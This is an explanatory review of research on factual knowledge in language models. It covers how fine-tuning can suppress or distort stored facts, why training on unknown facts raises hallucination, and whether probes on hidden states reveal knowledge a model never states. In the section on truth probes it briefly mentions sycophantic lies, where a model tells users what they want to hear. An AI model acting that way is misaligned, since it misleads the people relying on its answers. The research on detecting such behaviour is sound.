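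They then applied Active Reading to all six million Wikipedia articles they had collected, which produced a trillion tokens. After training on these, an eight-billion-weight model answered 23.5 percent of SimpleQA correctly, up from 7.3 percent. A Llama model 50 times its size answered 17.1 percent correctly. On two sets of more common questions, the smaller model improved by only two to four points. Rewriting can evidently make obscure facts available at a very large scale, but the SimpleQA score is still far below the 66 percent the same method achieved on a small collection, even allowing for some difference in the questions.

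### Facts memorized by rote

Two-stage training did work in Wu, Das and colleagues' experiment, where models memorized pairs of names separated by a meaningless symbol. Like Llama-2, these models had already been trained on web text, but they learned only 100 facts per relation, each without a surrounding document.

When Wu and colleagues left out the symbol and trained a model on the two names alone, later practice hardly helped with other facts. These bare pairs had no competing cues either, so the absence of such cues can't be the only reason the method works. The model also seems to need a consistent signal that a group of facts shares the same relation. An ordinary sentence could replace the symbol, but the model then lost accuracy on that sentence when it practiced a different wording.

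Later training appears to give the symbol its meaning. After training in English, the model could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, but only if the names stayed in English. The meaning it learns can be false. After a model had memorized pairs of mothers and children, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned it on statements that half of the mothers were abusing their children. The model then made the same claim about the other half, while still correctly matching mothers with their children.

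Real documents rarely contain such clean pairs. To use this method on the *Oppenheimer* article, a developer would have to find the sentence about Jennifer Lame, work out which film it refers to, and write a separate training example containing the film, a symbol for "editor" and her name. The method doesn't need many wordings of each fact, but someone has to rewrite the document first.

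## How fine-tuning can suppress a stored fact

In the experiments described so far, fine-tuning on questions either made stored facts easier to state or changed little, but it can also make them harder to state. A fine-tuned model may fail a question it used to answer correctly, even if every training example was true and none was about that fact. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) used a very small model to work out how this can happen while the fact stays in the weights.

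### Attention on the name and on the question

Their model is a transformer with a single layer. It processes two tokens, one for the subject and one for the question wording, such as "What is the occupation of". One matrix of weights, W_V, stores which answers go with each token. Another, W_KQ, determines how the model divides its attention between the two tokens. The scores of the possible answers are

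scores = a · W_V φ(s) + (1 − a) · W_V φ(q)

where φ(s) and φ(q) are the vectors for the subject and the question wording, and a is the share of attention on the subject. Fact salience is the score that the right answer gets from the subject alone:

S = φ(answer)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

Under some assumptions, salience has a lower limit that rises with the number of times the fact appears in pretraining.

The wording also gives scores to answers, but these are the same whoever the question is about. A question about an occupation favors common occupations such as "actor". If the wording favors its top answer over the right one by a margin d, the model answers wrongly whenever

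a · S ≤ (1 − a) · d

As a made-up example, suppose the right answer scores a × S and a generic answer scores (1 − a) × 3. The model then states a well-known fact with S = 6 whenever a is above 1/3, but states an obscure fact with S = 2 only when a is above 0.6. At a = 0.5, the generic answer scores 1.5. The well-known fact scores 3, so the model states it, but the obscure fact scores 1, so the model gives the generic answer. The model still stores the obscure fact exactly as before, and would state it again if it put more attention on the name.

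Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under mild assumptions, if a model answers every question correctly with equal attention on both tokens, then a suitable change to W_KQ alone will make it answer some incorrectly. The model still stores all the facts because W_V stays the same.

### Why true but obscure examples can do harm

Fine-tuning can produce this imbalance because it rewards whatever makes the right answer more probable. For each training question, the change in attention depends on how much the subject and the wording would each help:

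r_s = (φ(answer) − p)ᵀ W_V φ(s)
r_q = (φ(answer) − p)ᵀ W_V φ(q)

Here p is the model's current set of probabilities for the answers. The training step increases attention on the subject if r_s is larger and reduces it if r_q is larger.

When a model is fine-tuned on a question about a well-known actor's occupation, it already associates the name with "actor", so it learns to attend to names. If the actor is obscure, that association is weak, and the model can improve its answer more easily by relying on the word "occupation". This training step also changes attention for every other question with the same wording, so a true example about an obscure actor can make the model less likely to use what it has stored about a chemist.

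Ghosal and colleagues first tested this in a simulation where pretraining included every fact, but some subjects appeared much more often than others. Accuracy was about 10 points higher after fine-tuning on the most frequent subjects than after fine-tuning on the rarest. The gap appeared even when the model could recite all the facts, and it shrank with longer pretraining. The gap therefore seems to depend on how strongly the model has stored the facts, not just on whether it has.

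They then fine-tuned existing language models on questions from PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. In a controlled version, the answer to every training question was "USA", "soccer" or "actor". One training set had questions about popular subjects, such as the actor Vanessa Angel, and the other had questions about obscure ones, such as the actor Edwin Wallock. The test questions all had other answers, so a model could not get them right by habitually answering "actor".

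Accuracy was 44.5 percent after training on popular subjects and 37.4 percent after training on obscure ones. Without fine-tuning it was 20.1 percent, so even the obscure examples helped overall, presumably by teaching the model what kind of answer to give. Llama-2-7B also attended less to the subject after training on the obscure set. The two training sets gave similar results on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap widened as less popular questions were added. This fits the inequality, since the model can still give a highly salient fact when it pays little attention to the subject's name.

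Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on either the better-known or the lesser-known half of the training data from ordinary question sets. Models trained on the better-known half scored 7 points higher on history questions from MMLU, 6 points higher on PopQA and 4 points higher on EntityQuestions, a set of questions built from Wikidata. They also matched or beat models trained on all the data. Models trained on a random half did only slightly worse than those trained on the better-known half, which suggests that a moderate number of well-known facts can offset much of the harm from obscure ones.

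### Answers that become too common

Fine-tuning can also distort which answers a model gives. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (Kazemi, Mittal and Ramachandran, 2023) gives an example from T5, a Google model that fills in blanks. Before fine-tuning, T5 correctly completed "Marat Makhmutov was born in ___" with "Moscow". After fine-tuning on data in which Moscow and Baku were each the answer five times, it answered "Baku".

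Kazemi and colleagues call this frequency shock. Baku appears much less often than Moscow in pretraining data, so fine-tuning on equal numbers of examples for each overrepresents Baku relative to pretraining. To measure the effect, they fine-tuned the 11-billion-weight T5 on data in which every answer to a given type of question was equally frequent. They then counted how often it named ten common cities and ten rarely mentioned places. It named the rare places six times as often as before, and the share of those answers that were correct fell from 47.9 to 14.4 percent. It named the common cities less often, and the share of those answers that were correct rose from 41.2 to 68.5 percent.

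Whether fine-tuning helped overall depended on how well the training answers matched the test answers:

| Answers in training and test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Similar frequencies | 35.2% | 51.9% |
| Equal frequencies in training, natural ones in the test | 35.2% | 43.6% |
| No answers in common | 19.5% | 18.0% |

When the training and test sets had no answers in common, the model tended to pick from the training answers. Fine-tuning replaced a correct birthplace with a wrong one on 60 questions, and 59 of the wrong answers came from the training data.

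In the one-layer model, frequency shock raises the score that the wording gives to certain answers. One of those answers can then outscore the stored fact even if attention on the name doesn't change. But this can't explain the result of the controlled PopQA experiment, because both training sets had the same three answers.

Kazemi and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the fine-tuned model's scores with those of the original model, which they had given a few example questions. They also tried continuing to train T5 on its pretraining task alongside the questions. Using both methods raised accuracy from 43.6 to 47.2 percent in the middle condition of the table.

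### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

An obscure fact may be weakly stored or not stored at all, and popularity can't tell us which. A year before *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the model's knowledge of each fact directly. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions from EntityQuestions. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. They then recorded the model's most likely answer to each prompt, plus 16 random samples. This gave 170 answers per question and four categories:

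- **HighlyKnown:** the most likely answer is always right.
- **MaybeKnown:** the most likely answer is right for some prompts.
- **WeaklyKnown:** only random samples are ever right.
- **Unknown:** no answer is right.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size but with different shares of Unknown questions. The test asked about other facts, so to answer correctly, the model had to rely mainly on what it already knew. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes, removing these examples made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the training set, the Unknown examples greatly reduced test accuracy.

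A simple formula described test accuracy well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and u is the same fraction for Unknown examples. Learning an Unknown example lowered accuracy by about as much as learning a Known one raised it. The effect was in the same direction but weaker for types of fact that weren't in the training data.

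Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one category at a time:

| Training examples | Accuracy at best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

In the last row, the model failed almost half of the questions that it had answered correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning. Replacing the answers to Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented longer training from lowering accuracy. The model then answered only 56 to 59 percent of the questions, but its accuracy on those stayed at 61.8 percent.

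In the table, MaybeKnown examples also worked better than HighlyKnown ones, which complicates the advice to train on the best-known facts. A possible reason, based on Ghosal and colleagues' formulas, is that when the model already gives the right answer a probability near 1, φ(answer) − p is close to zero and the example teaches it very little. They mostly compared halves of the data, and the better-known half probably included many facts the model knew imperfectly. On the MMLU history questions, however, training on only the best-known 30 percent beat training on the whole set by up to 2.5 percent.

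Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found the same pattern in Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on 1,920 questions and averaged its accuracy over five levels of prior knowledge. It scored 45.5 percent after training on facts it had never completed correctly, 53.9 percent after training on the facts it had completed correctly most often, and 57.5 percent after training on facts it had completed correctly 25 to 50 percent of the time.

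Performance peaked at 240 fine-tuning questions, and models trained on 1,920 did up to 14 percent worse. Ye and colleagues then restored some of the weights to their values from before fine-tuning, starting with those that had changed most. They could undo up to 90 percent of the total change without lowering accuracy, and doing so sometimes raised accuracy by more than 10 percent. So some of the lost facts must still have been recoverable by combining the fine-tuned weights with original values.

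### Later tests of the attention explanation

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested the role of attention. They first taught a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights the biographies of 2,000 invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about birth years, death years, majors and universities. In one run, all the birth-year questions were about people the model had never encountered. Afterwards, it gave the correct birth year for people it did know 25.2 percent of the time, compared with 54.9 percent when all the training questions were about known people. Accuracy on the other three types of fact fell by at most about three points.

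Attention on the name fell along with accuracy. A few unknown facts did much more damage when the training data included no known facts of the same type. The one-layer model predicts this, because known facts with the same wording push attention back toward the name. Ending the training with a small batch of known facts restored attention and accuracy, even for types of fact that weren't in the batch. The same examples helped less when Dang and colleagues shuffled them into the rest of the training data.

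Adding a penalty for changes in the output of the model's attention layers reduced the damage. But on real questions from Wikidata, accuracy improved even though attention on the name fell further, so low attention on the name can't be the whole cause.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that training on unknown facts also harms newer models, but they revised the explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts. In their main model, a Qwen with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy on other known facts rose to 93 percent, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown ones. They found no such decline when they trained only on known facts.

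They then trained different parts of the network separately:

| Weights that fine-tuning could change | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward sublayers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |

In the one-layer model, the damage comes from changes to the attention weights. Here, freezing those weights did not reduce the damage, and training only those weights caused hardly any damage. Attention patterns can change even when the attention weights are frozen, because the hidden states entering the attention layers change. But the results still suggest that much of the damage comes from writing new facts into the network.

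Kaplan and colleagues taught a language model the countries of invented places. Some places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". When the model learned a million new facts, its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by up to 39 points with the realistic names, but never by more than 4 with the identifiers. It learned both kinds of new fact perfectly. With 10,000 facts, they also tried partly random names, and the drop in accuracy grew steadily with the similarity between the model's hidden states for the invented names and for real cities.

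In their account, learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the score of each possible answer y for Milan by

change = η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the size of the training step, the u's are the directions in the hidden state that stand for the answers, ū is their average under the model's current prediction, and the k's are the model's representations of the two names. The last factor is large for similar names, so the new fact also pushes Milan toward Greece. It is small for a random identifier.

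This result counts against two other explanations. If the model were running out of space, learning a million facts about random identifiers should also have displaced many old facts. Gekhman and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a model trained on unknown facts learns to answer without knowing, but it would have learned that habit just as well from the random identifiers.

Developers can avoid most of the damage and still teach new facts. Kaplan and colleagues kept a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalized the new model when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. This cut the drop in accuracy from 15 points to about 2. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with few explicit facts lowered accuracy by only 2.6 points.

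### Forgetting that further training reverses

When fine-tuning lowers a model's accuracy on a fact, it may have erased the fact or only made it harder to reach, and the drop in accuracy doesn't show which. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) found a way to tell the two apart. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it on questions about them. Then they began training it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100 percent to around 10 percent.

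At various points during this training, Zheng and colleagues copied the model, trained the copy for one pass on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was almost 100 percent for copies from the first 150 steps and still 96 percent for copies from the end. The half used for retraining didn't contain the answers to the test half, so the model must have kept nearly all of the facts. They conclude that the model had lost the ability to apply those facts to the questions. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the new training raised final accuracy on the original questions from 11 to 44 percent.

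A model can even recover some facts without being trained on them again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people. The groups shared no answers, so the first group's hometowns, for example, never appeared in the second. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. Although fine-tuning never included the first group, recall of that group's facts collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then began to decline slowly.

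Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified memory in which all subjects share part of their representation. Let α be the strength of the shared part and δ̄ the average error signal from the new facts. To a good approximation, the hidden state h of every old fact then moves in the same direction:

dh/dt = −α δ̄

This shift favors the new answers over the old ones but hardly changes the differences between the old facts. As in the frequency shock that Kazemi and colleagues observed, answers from recent training crowd out others.

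The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shift shared across facts shrinks the part of the hidden state that identifies a particular fact. This helps at first, because those parts still point to wrong answers for the new facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with recalling them, so further training reduces it, which also lets the model state the old facts again. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow decline.

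In the transformer, subtracting the average change in the answer scores removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. This shift came mostly from the weights that determine what attention passes on, and very little from those that determine where attention goes. Ghosal and colleagues had attributed the problem to where attention goes, but these results fit well with their broader point that fine-tuning can hide a fact without deleting it.

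Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, an open model with one billion weights, on real facts it could already recall. When they trained it on random facts about invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered. When they trained it on the manufacturers of real products, recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. They think recall kept falling because a product's name is a clue to the kind of company that makes it, so the shared shift stays useful and training never removes it. However, the two sets of facts differ in other ways, and the team tested only one pretrained model.

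Even in the product run, most of the old facts were still in the weights. When Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction of the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix, the model could again state most of the facts it had seemed to forget. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

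## Correct answers a model ranks first but never produces

Palit and colleagues recovered apparently forgotten facts by editing a model's weights, and Zheng and colleagues did so by training the model again. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues looked for inaccessible facts in ordinary chat models without changing the models. They collected many answers to each question and tested whether the hidden states separated right answers from wrong ones. For some questions, the right answer ranked first even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

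### Scoring every candidate answer

Because they distrust any single generated answer, Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge through comparisons between answers. A model that knows where the Empire State Building is should accept both "NYC" and "New York City". Let A be the set of right answers to a question q, in all their wordings, W the set of plausible wrong answers, and S a function that scores how likely an answer is to be right. The score for the question is the share of right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

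K_q = #{(a, w) : S(q, a) > S(q, w)} / (|A| · |W|)

K is the average of K_q over different wordings of the question. A random ranking gives about 0.5. K* is a stricter measure that equals 1 if every right answer outscores every wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

Both measures depend on the scoring function. External functions use only the probabilities that the model outputs, and the researchers tested three of them:

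- the probability of generating the answer, P(a | q) = ∏ p(a_i | q, a_1, …, a_{i−1})
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length of n tokens, P(a | q)^(1/n)
- P(True), the probability that the model chooses "correct" over "incorrect" when the prompt contains the question and one proposed answer

An internal function can also use the model's intermediate computations. Their internal function is a linear probe that reads the hidden state after the model processes the question and a candidate answer, and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if an internal function gives a significantly higher average K than every external function.

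One of their examples is the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2, an open model from Google, had six candidate answers:

| Candidate | Right? | Answer probability | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
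| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs. "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW" by answer probability, while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. Adjusting for length puts "BMW Group" just ahead of "Volvo" and lowers K to 2/8. P(True) gives "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, and a tie doesn't count as a correct ranking, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1.

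But the probe's highest score is only 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would label all six answers wrong. This doesn't affect K, which depends only on the order of the scores. A random order would put both right answers on top one time in 15, so this single example is weak evidence.

### A thousand attempts at each question

The main experiment put about 1,700 questions from EntityQuestions to chat versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, each with seven to nine billion weights. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author, because these answers are hard to guess and usually unambiguous. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues generated one answer by always taking the most probable next token, then sampled 1,000 more at random. The prompts asked for only the answer, so the models could not reason first, although reasoning can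 help newer models recall a fact.

For 64 percent of the questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidates. Another language model then labeled every candidate right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of these labels by hand and estimated that 91 to 100 percent of the answers this model labeled right were correct, depending on the relation.

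The probe gave a higher K than any external function in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than that of the best external function (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 14 percent for Llama, 48 percent for Mistral and 57 percent for Gemma. P(True) was the best external function every time, so the models were evidently better at checking an answer than at generating one. Llama's gap was small mainly because its P(True) scores were good.

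All of the sampled answers were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. For about one in six of these, or 9 percent of all questions, the probe still ranked the added reference answer above every wrong candidate. Gekhman and colleagues also give a stricter count of 7.2 percent, which includes only questions where the model gave the right answer a probability below 0.01.

The extra condition removes a fifth of the cases, which is odd because nearly every answer that never appeared should already meet it. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about once in 23,000 times (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004). The discrepancy may arise because the calculated probability of a short answer also covers longer answers that begin with the same words.

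The researchers then used the scores to choose one answer per question:

| Chosen answer | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 23.7% | 19.7% | 22.6% | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 22.3% |
| Probe's favorite sample | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% | 23.7% |
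| Probe's favorite, with the right answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% | 32.0% |
| A right sample, whenever there was one | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% | 44.3% |

Nobody could reach the 32.0 percent in practice, because it requires someone to supply the right answer. It roughly indicates how much accuracy the models lose by never generating answers that the probe would pick. The 23.7 percent is achievable but modest. The comparison leaves out selection by P(True), the best of the external functions, so we can't tell how much of the improvement needs access to hidden states.

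Gemma had the largest gap in K, yet choosing with the probe improved its accuracy by only one point. Gekhman and colleagues explain that K is higher when a model ranks every wording of the right answer highly, whereas choosing correctly requires only one right candidate at the top. Suppose there are two right and three wrong candidates. The order right, wrong, wrong, wrong, right gives a K of 3/6 and a correct choice, while wrong, right, right, wrong, wrong gives a higher K of 4/6 but a wrong choice. The 40 percent gap is therefore a poor guide to how many more questions a model could answer.

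### Earlier attempts to read truth from hidden states

In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search, a way to train truth probes without labels. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes the method as adding "True" and "False" to the same statement and searching for a direction in the hidden states that classifies one version as correct and the other as incorrect. If the probe gives the "True" version a probability of 0.9, it should give the "False" version about 0.1.

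Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on labeled statements in 2023. Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that such classifiers fail on simple negations, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A classifier that has only learned that "Paris" and "France" belong together would also accept "Paris is not the capital of France". How well these classifiers, or probes, work seems to depend on which layer of the model they read. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on ordinary statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer on, but between layers 4 and 10 they misclassified nearly every negated statement. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds.

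The closest forerunner of *Inside-Out* is *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with it. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on every task, most of all on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer across its samples. Because the probe could choose only from answers the model had generated, the experiment couldn't reveal facts the model never states.

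These probes have not worked as general truth detectors. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025), the directions for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and a probe trained on all tasks but one did not work well on the remaining task. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, probes transferred well among five kinds of truth but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together worked on all of them. This is compatible with the 2025 result because that probe was tested only on kinds it had been trained on. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports better transfer, with probes that generalized from simple statements to question answering.

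Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on the same four relations in the same format, so it only had to tell right from wrong answers to those kinds of questions. Their result is easier to defend because it doesn't require a general truth detector, but the narrow setup also gives the probe more ways to succeed that are unrelated to stored facts.

### What else the probe could be reading

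To keep the probe from learning the facts itself, Gekhman and colleagues excluded the people, products and works in the training questions from the test. They also trained classifiers on the text alone, using either its words or the average of a model's initial token vectors. On a test with one right and one wrong answer per question, these classifiers scored between 49 and 51 percent, even when they were multilayer neural networks. The probe scored 64 percent. This is good evidence that the probe used something the language model had computed, though 64 percent is only modestly better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

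In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found that such controls matter. They had small models write conclusions to logic problems, then trained probes on the models' hidden states to predict which conclusions were correct. Ten visible features of the answers, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, so a classifier could detect many errors without evaluating the logic.

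The probe in *Inside-Out* could still favor the reference answers because of their wording. In its training data, every right answer matched the database's wording exactly, while the wrong answers were sampled from the model at a setting that makes its choices more random. The probe might partly have learned to prefer clean names to sloppy ones, which would help it pick the reference answer whenever the researchers added one to the candidates. The results from the text-only classifiers are evidence against this, but neither kind of classifier was designed to detect sloppy wording.

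The probe may instead be detecting uncertainty. A model can represent that it has little information about an obscure singer, and a probe could use this to reject any record label the model generates for her. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a model can encode that an answer is wrong without encoding the right one. Comparing answers to the same question removes much of this problem, because uncertainty about the singer lowers all the scores alike and leaves their order unchanged. Gekhman and colleagues also trained the probe only on questions that the model answered correctly by default, pairing each right answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones.

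*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. In its experiments, the hidden states for wrong answers based on real associations looked much like those for right answers, while wrong answers without such a basis formed separate clusters. "BMW" is a wrong answer based on a real association, because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The probe rejected it, but if the paper is right, probes should generally reject an arbitrary company more easily. K counts every pair equally, so a long list of easy wrong answers could raise it. K* is less vulnerable to this, because a single plausible wrong answer ranked first makes it zero.

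The information a probe reads may also not be specific to the model. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that read another model's hidden states did about as well as probes that read the model's own, partly because the models succeeded or failed on the same questions about 80 percent of the time. Where two models differed, the model's own hidden states had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in mathematics. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about an individual model's memory, but that a probe can score well mostly by detecting which questions are hard. Ranking answers to a single question avoids the effect of difficulty, but *Inside-Out* does not test how well another model's hidden states would rank the same candidates.

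### Wording and luck

K averages over different wordings of a question, but Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording per question to save computation. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give a reason to think that using a single wording matters. They took true and false statements from four datasets and added typos or stray punctuation, changed the word order, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. Unlike most earlier researchers who tested truth probes, they trained new probes on each altered set, so a poor score could not simply mean that a probe was tested on text unlike its training data.

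On simple statements in their original form, linear probes, more flexible probes and P(True) all separated true from false almost perfectly in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A random true statement scored above a random false one at least 96 percent of the time. All three methods did worse as the text was altered to be less like what the model would expect to read, and the decline was just as large on questions the model answered correctly. The largest of the ten models, with 70 billion weights, was the least robust on the simple statements. Negating statements did not make the flexible probes less accurate, which suggests that earlier probes failed on negated statements because of how researchers had trained them.

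Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. That may be too strong, since a typo can damage the name the model needs to recall the fact, and typical users are unlikely to write with so much stray punctuation. For *Inside-Out*, the results suggest that K and especially K* would have been lower if the researchers had used many wordings, but not that the gap would have shrunk. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, P(True) deteriorated faster than the linear probe, so an unusual wording might even widen the gap.

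Some of the first places must also be due to luck. A probe always ranks something first, even if the model has stored nothing about the subject. With one right answer and m wrong ones, a random order puts the right one first with probability

1 / (m + 1)

The figures from the label check imply more than 200 different candidates per spouse question on average, so a right answer should rarely come first by luck there. Luck matters more for questions with few candidates. With four wrong answers, as in the B58 example, a single right answer would come first by chance one time in five. Gekhman and colleagues do not break down the 9 percent by number of candidates, so it is unclear how much of it could be luck.

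Chance also isn't quite the right baseline, because a probe can favor plausible answers without any knowledge of the fact. The probe in Dingeto's *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) identifies which of several candidate answers a model recognizes. It scored between 0.70 and 0.87 across eight models, where chance is 0.25, but it still scored between 0.28 and 0.40 on items the models did not know. When other researchers' training methods had removed a piece of knowledge from a model, the score fell to the level for unknown items. A similar baseline for the never-sampled answers would make the 9 percent much easier to interpret.

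### Whether the outputs already contain the ranking

Knowledge counts as hidden only if it exceeds what any external function can find from the model's output, but Gekhman and colleagues could try only three such functions. A better one might reduce the gap. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared a probe with several methods that use the output, in 12 models of 1.2 to 14.8 billion weights. The probe scored new answers along a direction in the hidden states, which they computed from 50 labeled questions by subtracting the average hidden state for wrong answers from the average for right ones.

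On three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, the probe did worse than the best method that showed the model lettered options and used its output, by 3.4 to 26.0 points in all 36 combinations of model and test. But it did better than scoring each answer by the probability of its text in 34 of the 36. Comparing the probe only with answer probabilities would therefore have suggested hidden knowledge in almost every case, even though comparing it with the lettered-option methods would have suggested none.

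All three external functions in *Inside-Out* score each answer separately, so "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" never appear together. Letting the model compare the answers might bring its output closer to the probe. But multiple-choice tests include many facts that models recall easily, and Armstrong and colleagues did not test answers that a model had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts. They also found an exception in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where the probe beat the output in 11 of 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. A probe given the answer without the question was 96 percent as accurate, so most of the advantage probably came from whether the answer itself looked true.

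Villuri and colleagues go further and argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no",

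m = score("yes") − score("no")

already reached 0.89. The difference was smaller for invalid conclusions, but it was always above zero, so the answer never changed. Moving the cutoff from zero to a fitted value raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In models with four and eight billion weights, the probe's advantage over m was only about 0.01.

This explanation does not directly apply to *Inside-Out*. A bad cutoff shifts the scores of all answers by the same amount, and K depends only on their order. If Gemma is too ready to call any answer correct, its K under P(True) stays the same unless the scores become so high that they tie. Gekhman and colleagues had in effect already given the outputs the best cutoff. The prompts for the logic problems also contain everything the model needs, whereas a question about a record label requires it to retrieve a fact. Still, the result is a good reason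 to distrust any claim of hidden knowledge based on comparing a probe only with the model's final answers.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when models answered wrongly or said they were unsure, the right answer was often among the tokens they rated most probable. Someone could find such an answer by looking further down the list of candidates or sampling a few more times, but neither method works for the 7.2 percent of questions in *Inside-Out*.

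### Recognizing an answer and producing one

Ranking "Volvo Buses" is easier than producing it. To produce the name, the model has to make each of its tokens probable from the question alone. To rank it, the model processes a supplied name, and the probe can use any link between that name and the question. The link might even run only from the answer to the subject. For example, a model could have learned from a page about Volvo Buses that the company makes the B58, and so produce the bus's name when given the company's, but still answer "BMW" when asked who makes the bus. *Inside-Out* doesn't test for one-way links, but they would produce the same pattern of scores.

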